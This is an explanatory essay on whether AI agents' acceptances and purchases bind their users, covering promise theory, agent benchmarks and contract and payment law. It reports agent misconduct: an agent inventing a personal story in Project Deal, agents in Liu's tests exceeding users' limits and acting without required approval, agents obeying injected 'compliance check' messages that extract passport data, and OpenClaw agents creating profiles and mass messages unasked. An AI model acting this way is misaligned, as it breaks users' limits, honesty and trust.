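Finally, suppose Nadia had installed the agent to sort her mail and had no idea it could answer invitations. None of the four accounts would then support the claim that she promised to come. Rawls requires a deliberate act and Raz requires an act intended to bind her, and she performed neither. She also did not intentionally lead the host to expect her or express any readiness to commit.

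Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that a man who says the words of a promise while secretly resolving not to keep it is still bound, but that a man who uses the words without knowing what they mean, and without intending to bind himself, is not. Nadia is closer to the second man, and had even less to do with the words than he did.

The host, however, has read a clear yes and bought food because of it. Even under Scanlon's theory, which is built on expectations, that reliance doesn't turn the agent's message into a promise that Nadia must keep. Of the several principles he proposes, only Principle F requires people to do what they led others to expect, according to Pomona College. Another requires people to take care not to create false expectations that could cause others significant loss. A third requires anyone who has created such an expectation, intentionally or carelessly,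 to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A warning may be enough, or compensation if the warning comes too late.

If Nadia clicked past a screen that listed "reply to invitations" among the agent's permissions, she was arguably careless and should at least warn the host. If nothing told her the agent could reply, she wasn't careless. But once she finds the acceptance, she knows that the host is expecting her and that one message would correct the mistake. If she then says nothing, she is misleading the host herself.

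Raz and Owens can reach a similar result without calling the acceptance a promise. The host has an interest in knowing how many people are coming, and Nadia can satisfy it with a correction. If she had promised to come, a correction would not be enough, because the host would also have a right to her company. How much the host spent affects what Nadia should do to make up for it, but on these accounts it doesn't turn the acceptance into a promise.

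Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, describes a dilemma for people who receive promises by email. They can recognise only promises they know a human wrote, which would make it much harder to promise anything online, or they can accept machine-written promises as real, which conflicts with the usual theory that a promise requires an intention. Cousens prefers the second option, and suggests that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", a running record of what the people in a conversation may take as settled. On this view, Nadia would count as coming to the dinner until somebody corrected the record, much as hosts count their guests whatever they think about intention.

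In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr doubts that people can always answer for such messages. He accepts that a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa is really dealing with Amazon. But he argues that when a more advanced assistant keeps learning after its sale and "promises" its owner something, it may not be appropriate to blame either the assistant or the company if the promise is broken. The person who receives a promise expects a particular person to answer for it. Löhr's examples concern owners and manufacturers, but the host could face the same problem if Nadia had no idea what her agent could do. Responsibility is easier to assign here because the message named Nadia, and she can take responsibility for it as soon as she finds it.

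### What Nadia should do about Saturday

Suppose Nadia finds the acceptance at noon on Friday, and the host has already spent $320 on food for eight. If she is free and would have said yes anyway, she can go. Whether she has to go depends on what she told the agent. If she told it to accept, she should go unless the host releases her or she has a serious reason not to. If she had put it in charge of her calendar, Rawls's argument from fairness and a generous reading of Principle F both favour going. Raz and Owens would probably agree if the dinner was the sort of invitation she meant the agent to accept, while Gilbert's account leaves her free to decline. If she didn't know the agent could accept invitations, she may decline on any of the four accounts.

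If the user isn't going to the dinner, she should tell the host at once. At noon on Friday the host may still be able to invite somebody else or freeze the fish, but by six on Saturday the message would save the host little more than waiting for her. She should also make clear whether she is correcting a mistake or asking the host to release her. "My assistant accepted before I'd seen this, and I can't come" is fine if she knew nothing about the acceptance, but it would be a lie if she told the agent to accept and has since had a better offer.

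She also owes the host an apology, even if she never promised anything, because software she installed caused the trouble. She shouldn't leave the apology to the agent. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Bullshit chatbot apologies*, point out that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and argue that chatbots only echo the words. Green and Michel likewise argue that an apology from a machine that can't feel regret is insincere. Under either argument, Nadia can still send an apology drafted by software if she reads it and means it. But if her agent detects the clash and sends "I'm so sorry!" before she knows about it, nobody has apologised to the host.

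If Nadia carelessly let the agent accept, Scanlon's principle about preventing losses supports her repaying whatever part of the $40 a warning could no longer save, at least if the loss is significant. She may have some reason to repay it even if she wasn't careless. Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that people can owe compensation without being at fault, largely because others need to be able to count on them. Such a debt typically arises from a responsibility they already had. Nadia was already responsible for answering her own invitations, and she kept that responsibility when she installed the software. Between friends, an offer of $40 in cash might well offend, and a bottle of wine or a return invitation would usually make better amends. But if the host had prepaid $150 for her seat at a restaurant, she should offer the money.

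### Accepted meetings at work

Suppose Nadia's agent also accepts a colleague's invitation to a budget meeting on Tuesday at ten. As with the host's invitation, accepting doesn't create a contract between Nadia and the colleague. But her employment contract usually lets her employer require her to attend meetings during working hours. If her manager requires her to attend this one, she has to go whether the agent accepted, declined or never saw the invitation.

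When attendance is optional, the convention view explains most of what Nadia owes. In some offices, "Accepted" means that the person will be there. In others, people accept everything and decide that morning whether to go, so colleagues don't rely much on an acceptance. An agent that accepts every meeting in a free slot commits Nadia to far more in the first kind of office. The employer can also decide what "Accepted" means, for instance by requiring staff to confirm personally when a decision needs their vote, or by banning personal agents from work calendars.

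Colleagues can lose more than a host does. If six people move their other work to meet Nadia, and she then says that her software accepted by mistake, she has wasted an hour of each person's time. Under Scanlon's principles, even if she never promised to come, she should tell them as soon as she notices the mistake, and before anyone travels or prepares slides for her. If she did promise, it may be unclear who can release her. The organiser can usually excuse one person from a routine update. But if the other five are coming only to hear Nadia's figures, the organiser's permission doesn't settle what she owes them, and she should ask them whether they want to move the meeting.

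## How well do agents judge what their user would agree to?

If Nadia's agent said yes only when she would have, she would rarely need to undo anything. Researchers have tested how close agents come to this, mostly with invented users whose preferences they could write down in advance. In two experiments at the AI company Anthropic, the users were real people who gave up their own belongings.

### A market run by agents

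Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling the company's model, Claude, what they might sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Those answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled with one another in Slack, a workplace chat program. They never asked their users for approval, and the users couldn't step in. Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges their agents agreed to would really take place.

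The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and nobody had set out to cheat them.

One employee's agent judged his taste in snowboards correctly but didn't know what he had at home, and it bought him the exact one he already owned. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague's agent accepted after a long exchange. During that exchange, one of the two agents apologized for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place and now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation", all of which it had invented. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

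The two employees and the dog went on the outing anyway. The employees had joined the experiment knowing that their agents' deals would stand, so they had agreed in advance to far more than Nadia had when she found a dinner in her calendar. The made-up claim about moving house did no harm between colleagues, but a decorator who read the same claim about Nadia might plan his work around an empty hall.

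### Better models got better prices

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. Only one was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had finished a survey about all four. In two versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

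Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these were sizeable differences. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

Participants barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Some may have cared more about which items they ended up with than about a few dollars. But users can't conclude from feeling satisfied that their agent got a good price.

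Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave it paid no less.

### Learning what someone wants

A second Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (September 2026), tested more directly how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

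Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short chat. It found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and less because of how they traded. Still, an agent with that success rate would often choose the wrong one of two invitations for Nadia. If it can learn from what it reads, it could find out more about her from her mailbox than from a five-minute chat.

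CalConflictBench, a test from January 2026, suggests that judging what a user would agree to is harder than it sounds. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) created year-long calendars for ten fictional people in two organizations, with jobs such as chief executive or doctoral student. Each person had priorities, such as deadlines or managing staff, which the agent could not see. In the main comparison, five events overlapped each time, and the agent had to accept one and decline the rest. It received feedback after each decision and could look back at the last 20. The agent made 104 decisions for each person.

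OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the wrong event 35% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 38%. An agent choosing at random would have been wrong 80% of the time, so both models' choices reflected a good deal of what mattered to each person. But they hardly improved over a year of corrections. GPT-5's error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, and some other models got slightly worse.

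Giving the agent a longer history didn't reliably help. Li and colleagues did better with a method that keeps a written list of the user's apparent priorities, updates it after new decisions, and trains the model to use it. With that method, the error rate fell by 76% between the first and last quarters. All the commercial models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may learn faster. The test was also stricter than real life in one respect, because the agent could not ask its user which event to accept.

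### Knowing the preference and giving it away

An agent can also know exactly what its user wants and still settle for something worse. To study this, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) gave agents their users' preferences as numbers and had them arrange meetings and buy products. It scored both the result and how the agent reached it.

*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user. Suppose Nadia and a colleague are both free on Tuesday at 9, 11 and 3. Nadia rates those times 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and her colleague ranks them in the reverse order. For Nadia's agent, a meeting at 9 scores 0, a meeting at 3 scores 1, and a meeting at 11 scores (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 0.38. The same method works for prices. If Nadia would pay up to $2,600 to have her hall decorated and the decorator would accept as little as $2,000, a deal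 at $2,400 saves her $200 of a possible $600 and scores 0.33.

An agent may get a good result only because the other side happens to propose a good time. *Due diligence* therefore measures how often the agent's decisions match a simple set of rules for a competent representative. Suppose the colleague asks to meet at 10, when Nadia is at the dentist. The agent checks her calendar, as the rules require. It then asks the colleague to suggest another time instead of proposing 3, and accepts 11 instead of making a counteroffer. One of its three decisions matched the rules, so it scores 0.33.

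Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other side was always Gemini 3 Flash, which made the first proposal. In the calendar tasks, that proposal clashed with something already in the user's calendar, but at least three other times suited both sides. In the purchases, the seller's opening price was more than the buyer would pay, but a lower price was acceptable to both. Each negotiation could last up to ten rounds.

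The agents nearly always booked the meeting or completed the purchase. But all four models scored close to zero on the purchases, meaning they paid nearly as much as their users were willing to pay. Instructions to consult every source and push for the best result helped some models. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the purchases, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. In one calendar task, GPT-4.1 double-booked its user because it accepted the first proposed time without checking.

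The agents' average calendar scores are harder to interpret. The post reports that they fell below 0.5, but also that every model was "robust" in more than half of the calendar tasks, which requires at least 0.5 for both outcome and diligence. Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of them, so its average outcome would be at least 0.45 even if it had scored zero in the rest. For that average to be below 0.5, almost all of its robust results would need outcome scores at or just above 0.5. The post doesn't explain this. The two figures may come from different prompts, or the average may combine all four models. The poor purchase results don't have this problem. GPT-4.1 scored low on both measures in 95% of the purchases, and the other three models usually negotiated diligently but still got bad prices.

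Microsoft had already seen agents settle too quickly. In a market it simulated in 2025, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time, without looking at alternatives. At that highest rate, Nadia's decorator would usually get the first price he named.

The other side can also exploit this readiness to agree. When Microsoft Research had the other side use manipulative tactics in arranging meetings, models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with it, and users got much worse results. Agents refused more often when making purchases, perhaps because a pushy seller is easier to recognize than a pushy colleague.

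A low score doesn't always mean that the user would have objected. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler", and an agent that followed that instruction would score badly on outcome. Microsoft Research accepts that pressing a senior executive for a better time could damage a relationship that matters more than the time slot. Nadia, for example, might be happy to meet her manager at 9.

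### Newer scores on similar tasks

In August 2026, Hua, Huang and colleagues tested models on adapted versions of Microsoft's calendar and purchase tasks in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They also trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to negotiate for its user. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Model, tested by Hua and colleagues (August 2026) | Calendar | Purchases |
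|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.573 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.643 | 0.727 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.702 | 0.985 |
| Small model before training | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Small model after training on each task | 0.540 | 0.838 |

GPT-5.5 captured nearly all the available value for its buyers. Much of the difference from the May results must come from how the two teams set up the negotiations, because GPT-4.1, which appears in both tests, also rose from almost nothing to 0.804. In the August results, GPT-5.5 did best on both tasks, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

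Hua and colleagues argue that assistants bargain weakly because companies train them to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus, which suits a conversation with the user but not a negotiation on the user's behalf. Their small model opened below the buyer's target price in only 3% of cases before they trained it, and in 78% afterwards. Developers can therefore teach even a small model to bargain harder for its user, though a user can't easily tell whether they have.

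### Meetings with several agents

When several people's agents arrange a meeting, each one sees only its own user's calendar. *CalBench*, a test by Zou, Yao and colleagues (May 2026), gave each of five agents a private calendar and had them schedule five meetings in turn, each for three of the five users. The agents exchanged messages, and then each wrote the meeting into its own calendar. They could move errands to make room, with a penalty that depended on how much the change would disturb the user.

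A meeting counted as scheduled only if all three agents had put it in the same slot without breaking an earlier meeting. When moving any errand carried the same penalty, the seven models tested scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. When the penalties differed, the best model scheduled 84%. Failures like these can leave one person waiting at ten for someone whose calendar has the meeting at eleven, although both agents said yes, a problem that doesn't arise with a single acceptance.

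Even successful schedules sometimes moved errands unnecessarily. GPT-5.4 Mini had the most trouble when some errands mattered more than others. Its avoidable penalty rose from 0.40 to 1.49 per user in each set of meetings, on a scale where moving one errand carries a penalty of 1 to 3. In early trials, the models had often treated penalties of 1, 2 and 3 as much the same, so Zou and colleagues showed them as 1, 10 and 100 instead. An agent may therefore give little weight to a user's remark that one appointment is "a bit more important" than another.

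Agents also had to decide how much to reveal. DeepSeek V4 Pro caused the least avoidable disruption when all errands counted equally, but it revealed the most about when its users were busy. An agent that reveals little protects its user's privacy, but the other agents may then choose a time without knowing how inconvenient it is for that user.

### Ignoring the user's limits

Agreeing to a poor deal within the user's instructions is a different failure from agreeing to something the user told the agent to refuse or ask about first. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested for the second in 1,435 simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, rent deposits and private sales. The agents had two limits. Nadia's agent, for example, might be allowed to accept any quote up to $2,000 alone, but have to ask her about quotes between $2,000 and $2,400 and refuse anything higher.

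The 17 models broke the outer limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. In 2% to 23%, they accepted an offer that required approval, or shared a protected document, without asking. Asking would have used only one of their ten turns. When the user tightened the outer limit partway through, 15% of the agreements reached afterwards broke the new limit, and most of those would have been acceptable under the old one.

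48% of the agreements broke at least one of the duties that Liu took from agency law. That figure overstates Nadia's decorator problem because it includes leaks of private information. The most common leak was telling the other side the user's limit. In a dispute with an internet provider, for example, one agent asked for a $165 credit but added that its client needed at least $145. The provider had offered $140, and the two sides settled at exactly $145. The user might have accepted that amount, but would probably not have wanted the agent to reveal it as their minimum.

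Some agents also followed instructions from the other side. In one negotiation, a message contained a fake "compliance check" asking for a passport number and home address, and the agent sent both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed hidden instructions of this kind in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included them.

The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, got the right result without breaching these duties 75% of the time, while four others did so only 6% to 8% of the time. A simple program with fixed rules scored 92%, although its rules drew on some knowledge of how Liu had built the test. All 17 models were ones that anyone can download, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The strongest commercial models would probably do better. But a private limit probably wouldn't protect Nadia from the decorator's claim, so even a model that ignores her limit in one negotiation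 out of fifty could leave her with a contract she had tried to rule out.

### Reports from early users

Tests like these measure agents in situations that researchers have thought of. In early 2026, users of OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts, described situations that nobody had planned. Their stories are much weaker evidence than the tests, because the users reported them themselves and they don't show how often such situations arise.

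Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to see what it could do. According to the news agency AFP, he later discovered that it had created a profile for him on a dating site for AI agents and was screening possible matches. He hadn't asked for this, and he felt the profile didn't really represent him. But he had encouraged the agent to explore, so it is hard to say whether it ignored his wishes or took a vague instruction too far. Anyone who replied to the profile would have had reason to think he wanted a date.

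Another user wrote on social media that his agent had misread one of his replies and started an argument with his insurer, Lemonade. He said the company then reopened a claim it had been about to reject, and he seemed pleased. This is the least documented of the three incidents, because the only source is his short post. If his account is accurate, a message he would not have sent got him a result he wanted, and he let the dispute continue after he learned of the message.

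The third incident involved no agreement. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, told Bloomberg that after he gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to other contacts. This account is better documented than the insurance story because a named person gave it to a news organization. But without the agent's log, we can't tell what Boyd had asked it to do, or whether any of the messages contained something a contact might have taken as a promise.

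## Can the user undo the commitment, and who pays?

Suppose Nadia tells her agent, "Book me a hotel in Chicago for the conference, three nights, $500 at most." The agent books a non-refundable $900 room on the hotel's website and charges it to her saved card. She reads the confirmation an hour later. As with the decorator, her private limit probably doesn't prevent a contract.

The user can try to undo her contract with the hotel, dispute the $900 payment with her bank, or claim the money from the company that built the agent. Succeeding at one doesn't decide the others, so the hotel can still claim the $900 from her if her bank reverses the charge.

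### Errors under UETA

Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual undo an error she makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if the other side's program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other side that she didn't mean to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return whatever she received, and must not have used it or benefited from it.

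The commissioners were thinking of someone who types 1,000 when she wants 100. They expected the rule to encourage businesses to add a confirmation screen, because customers generally can't use section 10(2) against a business that has one.

Stern and Greenwood read the provision more generously. They think users can reverse a purchase if their own shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. This would hold even if the agent's maker has disclaimed responsibility, since the parties can't vary the rule by contract. On that reading, Nadia has an excellent case. Nobody asked her to confirm the price, she can write to the hotel within minutes, and she has not slept in the room.

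The text doesn't fit that reading well. Nadia made no error, and the program that did was her own, not the hotel's. She could answer that if the hotel relies on section 9 to make the agent's click her act, then the error in the click is arguably hers too. But a court that accepted this would still ask whether the hotel's website had offered a chance to correct the error. Most hotel websites show the total and the cancellation terms on a last page before payment, and her agent went straight past it.

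She might instead argue that the agent belongs to the company that built it, and that she was therefore dealing with another person's electronic agent when she gave it instructions. This would help most if she had typed "$5,000" by accident. But the "other person" would then be the AI company, and it's hard to see how an error in her dealings with that company would release her from a contract with a hotel.

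Section 10(1) has a separate rule for parties who have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, though few consumers have such an agreement with a hotel. If one side follows the procedure and the other misses an error it would have caught by doing the same, the side that followed it can avoid the result. Suppose Nadia belonged to the hotel's loyalty program, and she and the hotel had agreed that it would text her a code before taking any prepaid booking. If the hotel skipped that step, she could probably cancel.

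### A mistake that the other side should have noticed

Where neither rule applies, section 10 leaves errors to the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test for a mistake by one party, from section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially hurt the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of the mistake. Finally, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (extremely unjust).

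Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note saying that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether errors by AI agents are now so familiar that people accept the risk when they use an agent. Section 154 of the Restatement gives the hotel some support, because it places the risk on a person who knows that her knowledge is limited but treats it as sufficient.

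Nadia's difficulty is that $900 for three nights in Chicago looks normal. Her case would be stronger if the agent had written to the hotel's booking desk, "My client can't go above $500," and then accepted $900 in the next message, because the hotel would have had good reason to suspect that something was wrong. A leak like those in Liu's negotiations could therefore become the user's best evidence of a mistake.

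### *Quoine v. B2C2*

If the hotel also automates its bookings, perhaps nobody there looked at this one, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the case about the cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market rate.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed many of the orders on it through a program that used prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 it changed some login details but didn't update the program, so the program stopped placing new orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software treated two customers who had traded with borrowed funds as unable to cover their positions. It closed those positions by buying ether for them at the best price available.

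That price came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program used a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for about 3,090 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so four of the five judges considered the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, who had designed its software and chosen the fallback price. They found no point between his writing the program and the trades at which he had realized that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept that price and had meant to profit from it. They also thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms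 of the trades. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, a company shouldn't keep a windfall just because a computer collected it before a person could check the trades.

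Neither approach helps Nadia with a $900 room, since the people who set up the booking system knew nothing about her limit, and a clerk who saw the booking would have noticed nothing odd. The two approaches would probably lead to different results if the agent had paid $90,000. Mance would probably release her from the contract. Under the majority's test she might lose, unless the hotel's programmer had foreseen such payments and meant to exploit them. The majority's test also covers only deterministic programs. If the hotel used a language model to negotiate its rates, there might be no programmer who had considered the price.

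### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and that December the UN General Assembly recommended that all countries consider it. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. Unlike UETA's comments, the official guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals directly with AI systems that behave unpredictably.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests identifying the person with the strongest link to the action by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the result. The user doesn't need to have known about each step. Under article 7(3), nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

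Nadia deployed the agent, gave it a budget and got a room in her name, so the booking is hers. The agent's maker runs the system, but the guide distinguishes those who run such systems from those who use them to make contracts.

Attribution doesn't decide whether the user has to pay. UNCITRAL included article 8 as an option for countries that want a special rule on unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if the user "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

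The guide explains both conditions. A court would consider the type of transaction, the parties' past dealings and perhaps the information the user had about the system, even though she may not have understood it. Her personal expectations aren't decisive. The drafters had in mind outcomes so different that she wouldn't have made the contract, or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. For the other party, it's enough that it knew or that a reasonable person in its position would have known.

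Nadia has a fair argument on the first condition, because she set a clear limit and the agent spent almost twice that. The hotel could answer that agents are known to make unwanted purchases. She fails the second condition unless the agent revealed her budget. Article 8 therefore protects a user from another party who exploits a visible malfunction, but not from one who simply accepts a booking.

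That comes close to the American law of mistake, except that Article 8 applies whether the program worked as designed, had a bug or was hacked, so the parties needn't argue about whether software can be mistaken. But it applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a hotel could try to exclude it in its terms. It also leaves open who has to prove what.

The Model Law's text doesn't exclude consumers, but it leaves consumer protection to other laws. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an association of European judges, academics and practicing lawyers, published model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Like the Model Law, these rules start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer. Because they build on EU consumer law, they focus more on preserving the protections she would have if she made the purchase herself.

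### A right to change one's mind

The most useful of those protections is a general consumer right, not one specific to AI. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys from a business online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the date of the contract for services. If the seller didn't tell her about the right, she gets up to another 12 months. Since June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function.

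A consumer whose agent orders the wrong coat can send it back without proving an error or mentioning the agent, though she may have to pay the postage. This right applies only to purchases from businesses, so it wouldn't have helped the Anthropic employee whose agent bought a duplicate snowboard from a colleague.

The directive also excludes some purchases from this right, including custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure events for a specific date. Businesses that sell dated services hold a place for the customer and may not be able to resell it. Most passenger transport is excluded too, so the right gives little protection when an agent books travel. Even if Nadia lived in France and had booked a hotel in Lyon, she couldn't use the 14 days to cancel her $900 room.

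For downloads and streaming, the consumer loses the right to cancel once the supply begins, if she expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that she would lose the right. Websites usually collect both statements with a tick box. If an agent ticks the box, the user faces the same argument as with any other term that her agent accepted and she never saw.

US law gives consumers no general right to withdraw from online purchases, but some narrower rules would cover bookings like Nadia's. California requires hotels in the state to let guests cancel without penalty for 24 hours after booking, if they booked at least 72 hours before check-in. If the conference were in Los Angeles and still a week away, Nadia could get her $900 back by canceling within 24 hours of booking. Federal rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours on bookings made at least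 a week before departure.

For the $39 subscription, Nadia could rely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires a business that charges a customer automatically to clearly disclose the main terms before taking her billing details, get her "express informed consent", and give her a simple way to stop the charges. Nadia can argue that a program's click isn't informed consent, and the service can answer that it disclosed the terms on the page, whether a person or a program read them. Either way, she must be able to stop future payments easily.

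### Backing out at a price

Someone with no right to cancel a contract can still refuse to go ahead with it and pay damages instead. If a customer backs out of hiring a decorator, courts usually award him damages rather than force her to let him into her home. The damages put him in the position he would have been in if she had kept the contract.

Suppose Nadia cancels the $2,400 job on Friday. The decorator saves $500 on paint and $300 on a helper, so he loses $1,600. If her cancellation frees him to take another job that week and earn $1,000 after expenses, his loss falls to $600. He can't recover a loss he could reasonably have avoided, so he can't simply leave the week empty and charge her for it. She is likely to owe less the earlier she tells him.

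With a non-refundable booking, by contrast, the hotel already has the whole price, and Nadia has to find a reason to get it back. She can ask the hotel to change the dates or to refund her if it resells the room. Hotels sometimes agree, and a request made within an hour of booking is much easier to grant than one made the night before the stay. If she needs a room in Chicago anyway, she could keep this one. She would then have accepted the contract, but she would lose only the $400 above her limit instead of the full $900.

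### If she paid by debit card

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits how much a consumer can lose through unauthorized electronic transfers from a bank account. If a thief uses her debit card and she reports the theft within two business days of learning that the card is gone, she loses at most $50.

But if she gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank that they may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this rule to a relative or co-worker who takes more than the consumer allowed. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* also applies it to AI agents, and calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled".

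Nadia probably can't avoid the exception by arguing that it applies to a "person" and that software isn't one. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself, and it was authorized. If it is more than a tool, the bank can say that she gave her card to the company that runs it, and a company is a person under the regulation. Either way, she pays the $900. She can protect herself only against future payments, by removing the card from the agent and telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission to use it.

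### If she paid by credit card

Regulation Z, the corresponding rule for credit cards, also sets a $50 limit. It counts a use as unauthorized if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. The agent had actual authority to spend $500. For the $900 booking, the card issuer would have to rely on apparent authority, which depends on how the arrangement looked to outsiders. Goodwin's lawyers think this standard "arguably covers" an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

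An older case, *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), supports them. A company let a man who worked on its leased jet use a fuel credit card, but only for flights by its own executives. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for chartered flights. A federal appeals court held the company responsible, because fuel sellers saw a man with a valid card and couldn't know about the restriction. Nadia's hotel was in a similar position.

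Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement, and needn't pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck her bags. The passenger might argue that she didn't authorize a ticket nobody can use.

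Nadia's hotel, by contrast, is ready to provide the exact room the agent booked. She can say she never accepted it, but her real complaint is about the price. Goodwin warns merchants to expect such disputes from customers who dislike what their agent chose, and notes that the merchant usually bears the loss if the issuer credits the customer. So the credit card gives her a better chance of getting her money back than the debit card, though largely because a small hotel may not think $900 is worth contesting.

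Card networks have begun to add their own rules. According to Goodwin, Visa requires platforms that let agents place orders to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Those records could prove that Nadia had set a $500 limit, but they would help her more against the platform than against the hotel, which never saw them.

### Banks write their own rules

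In October and November 2026, several large US banks told customers they would be responsible for what outside AI agents did with their accounts. Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens followed JPMorgan and Bank of America. The banks say they won't reverse transactions that automated assistants started, even mistaken ones. Under Citi's terms, the customer is responsible even if hackers break into the agent and use her login. Customers who use Citi's own AI agents don't take on this extra liability. Wells Fargo issued a similar notice, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

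For an agent that overspends, these terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already provides. The clause on hacking is more doubtful. A customer hasn't given her login to a thief who steals it from an AI company. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let a bank use a contract to waive the customer's rights, and under the commentary to Regulation E, a customer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability. A customer whose agent was hacked should therefore still report the transfer as unauthorized, regardless of the agreement's terms.

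Banks have some legitimate worries about AI agents. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America said in October it was restricting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. The bank also said that a human should approve money leaving an account. But banks also have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle savings to accounts that pay more interest.

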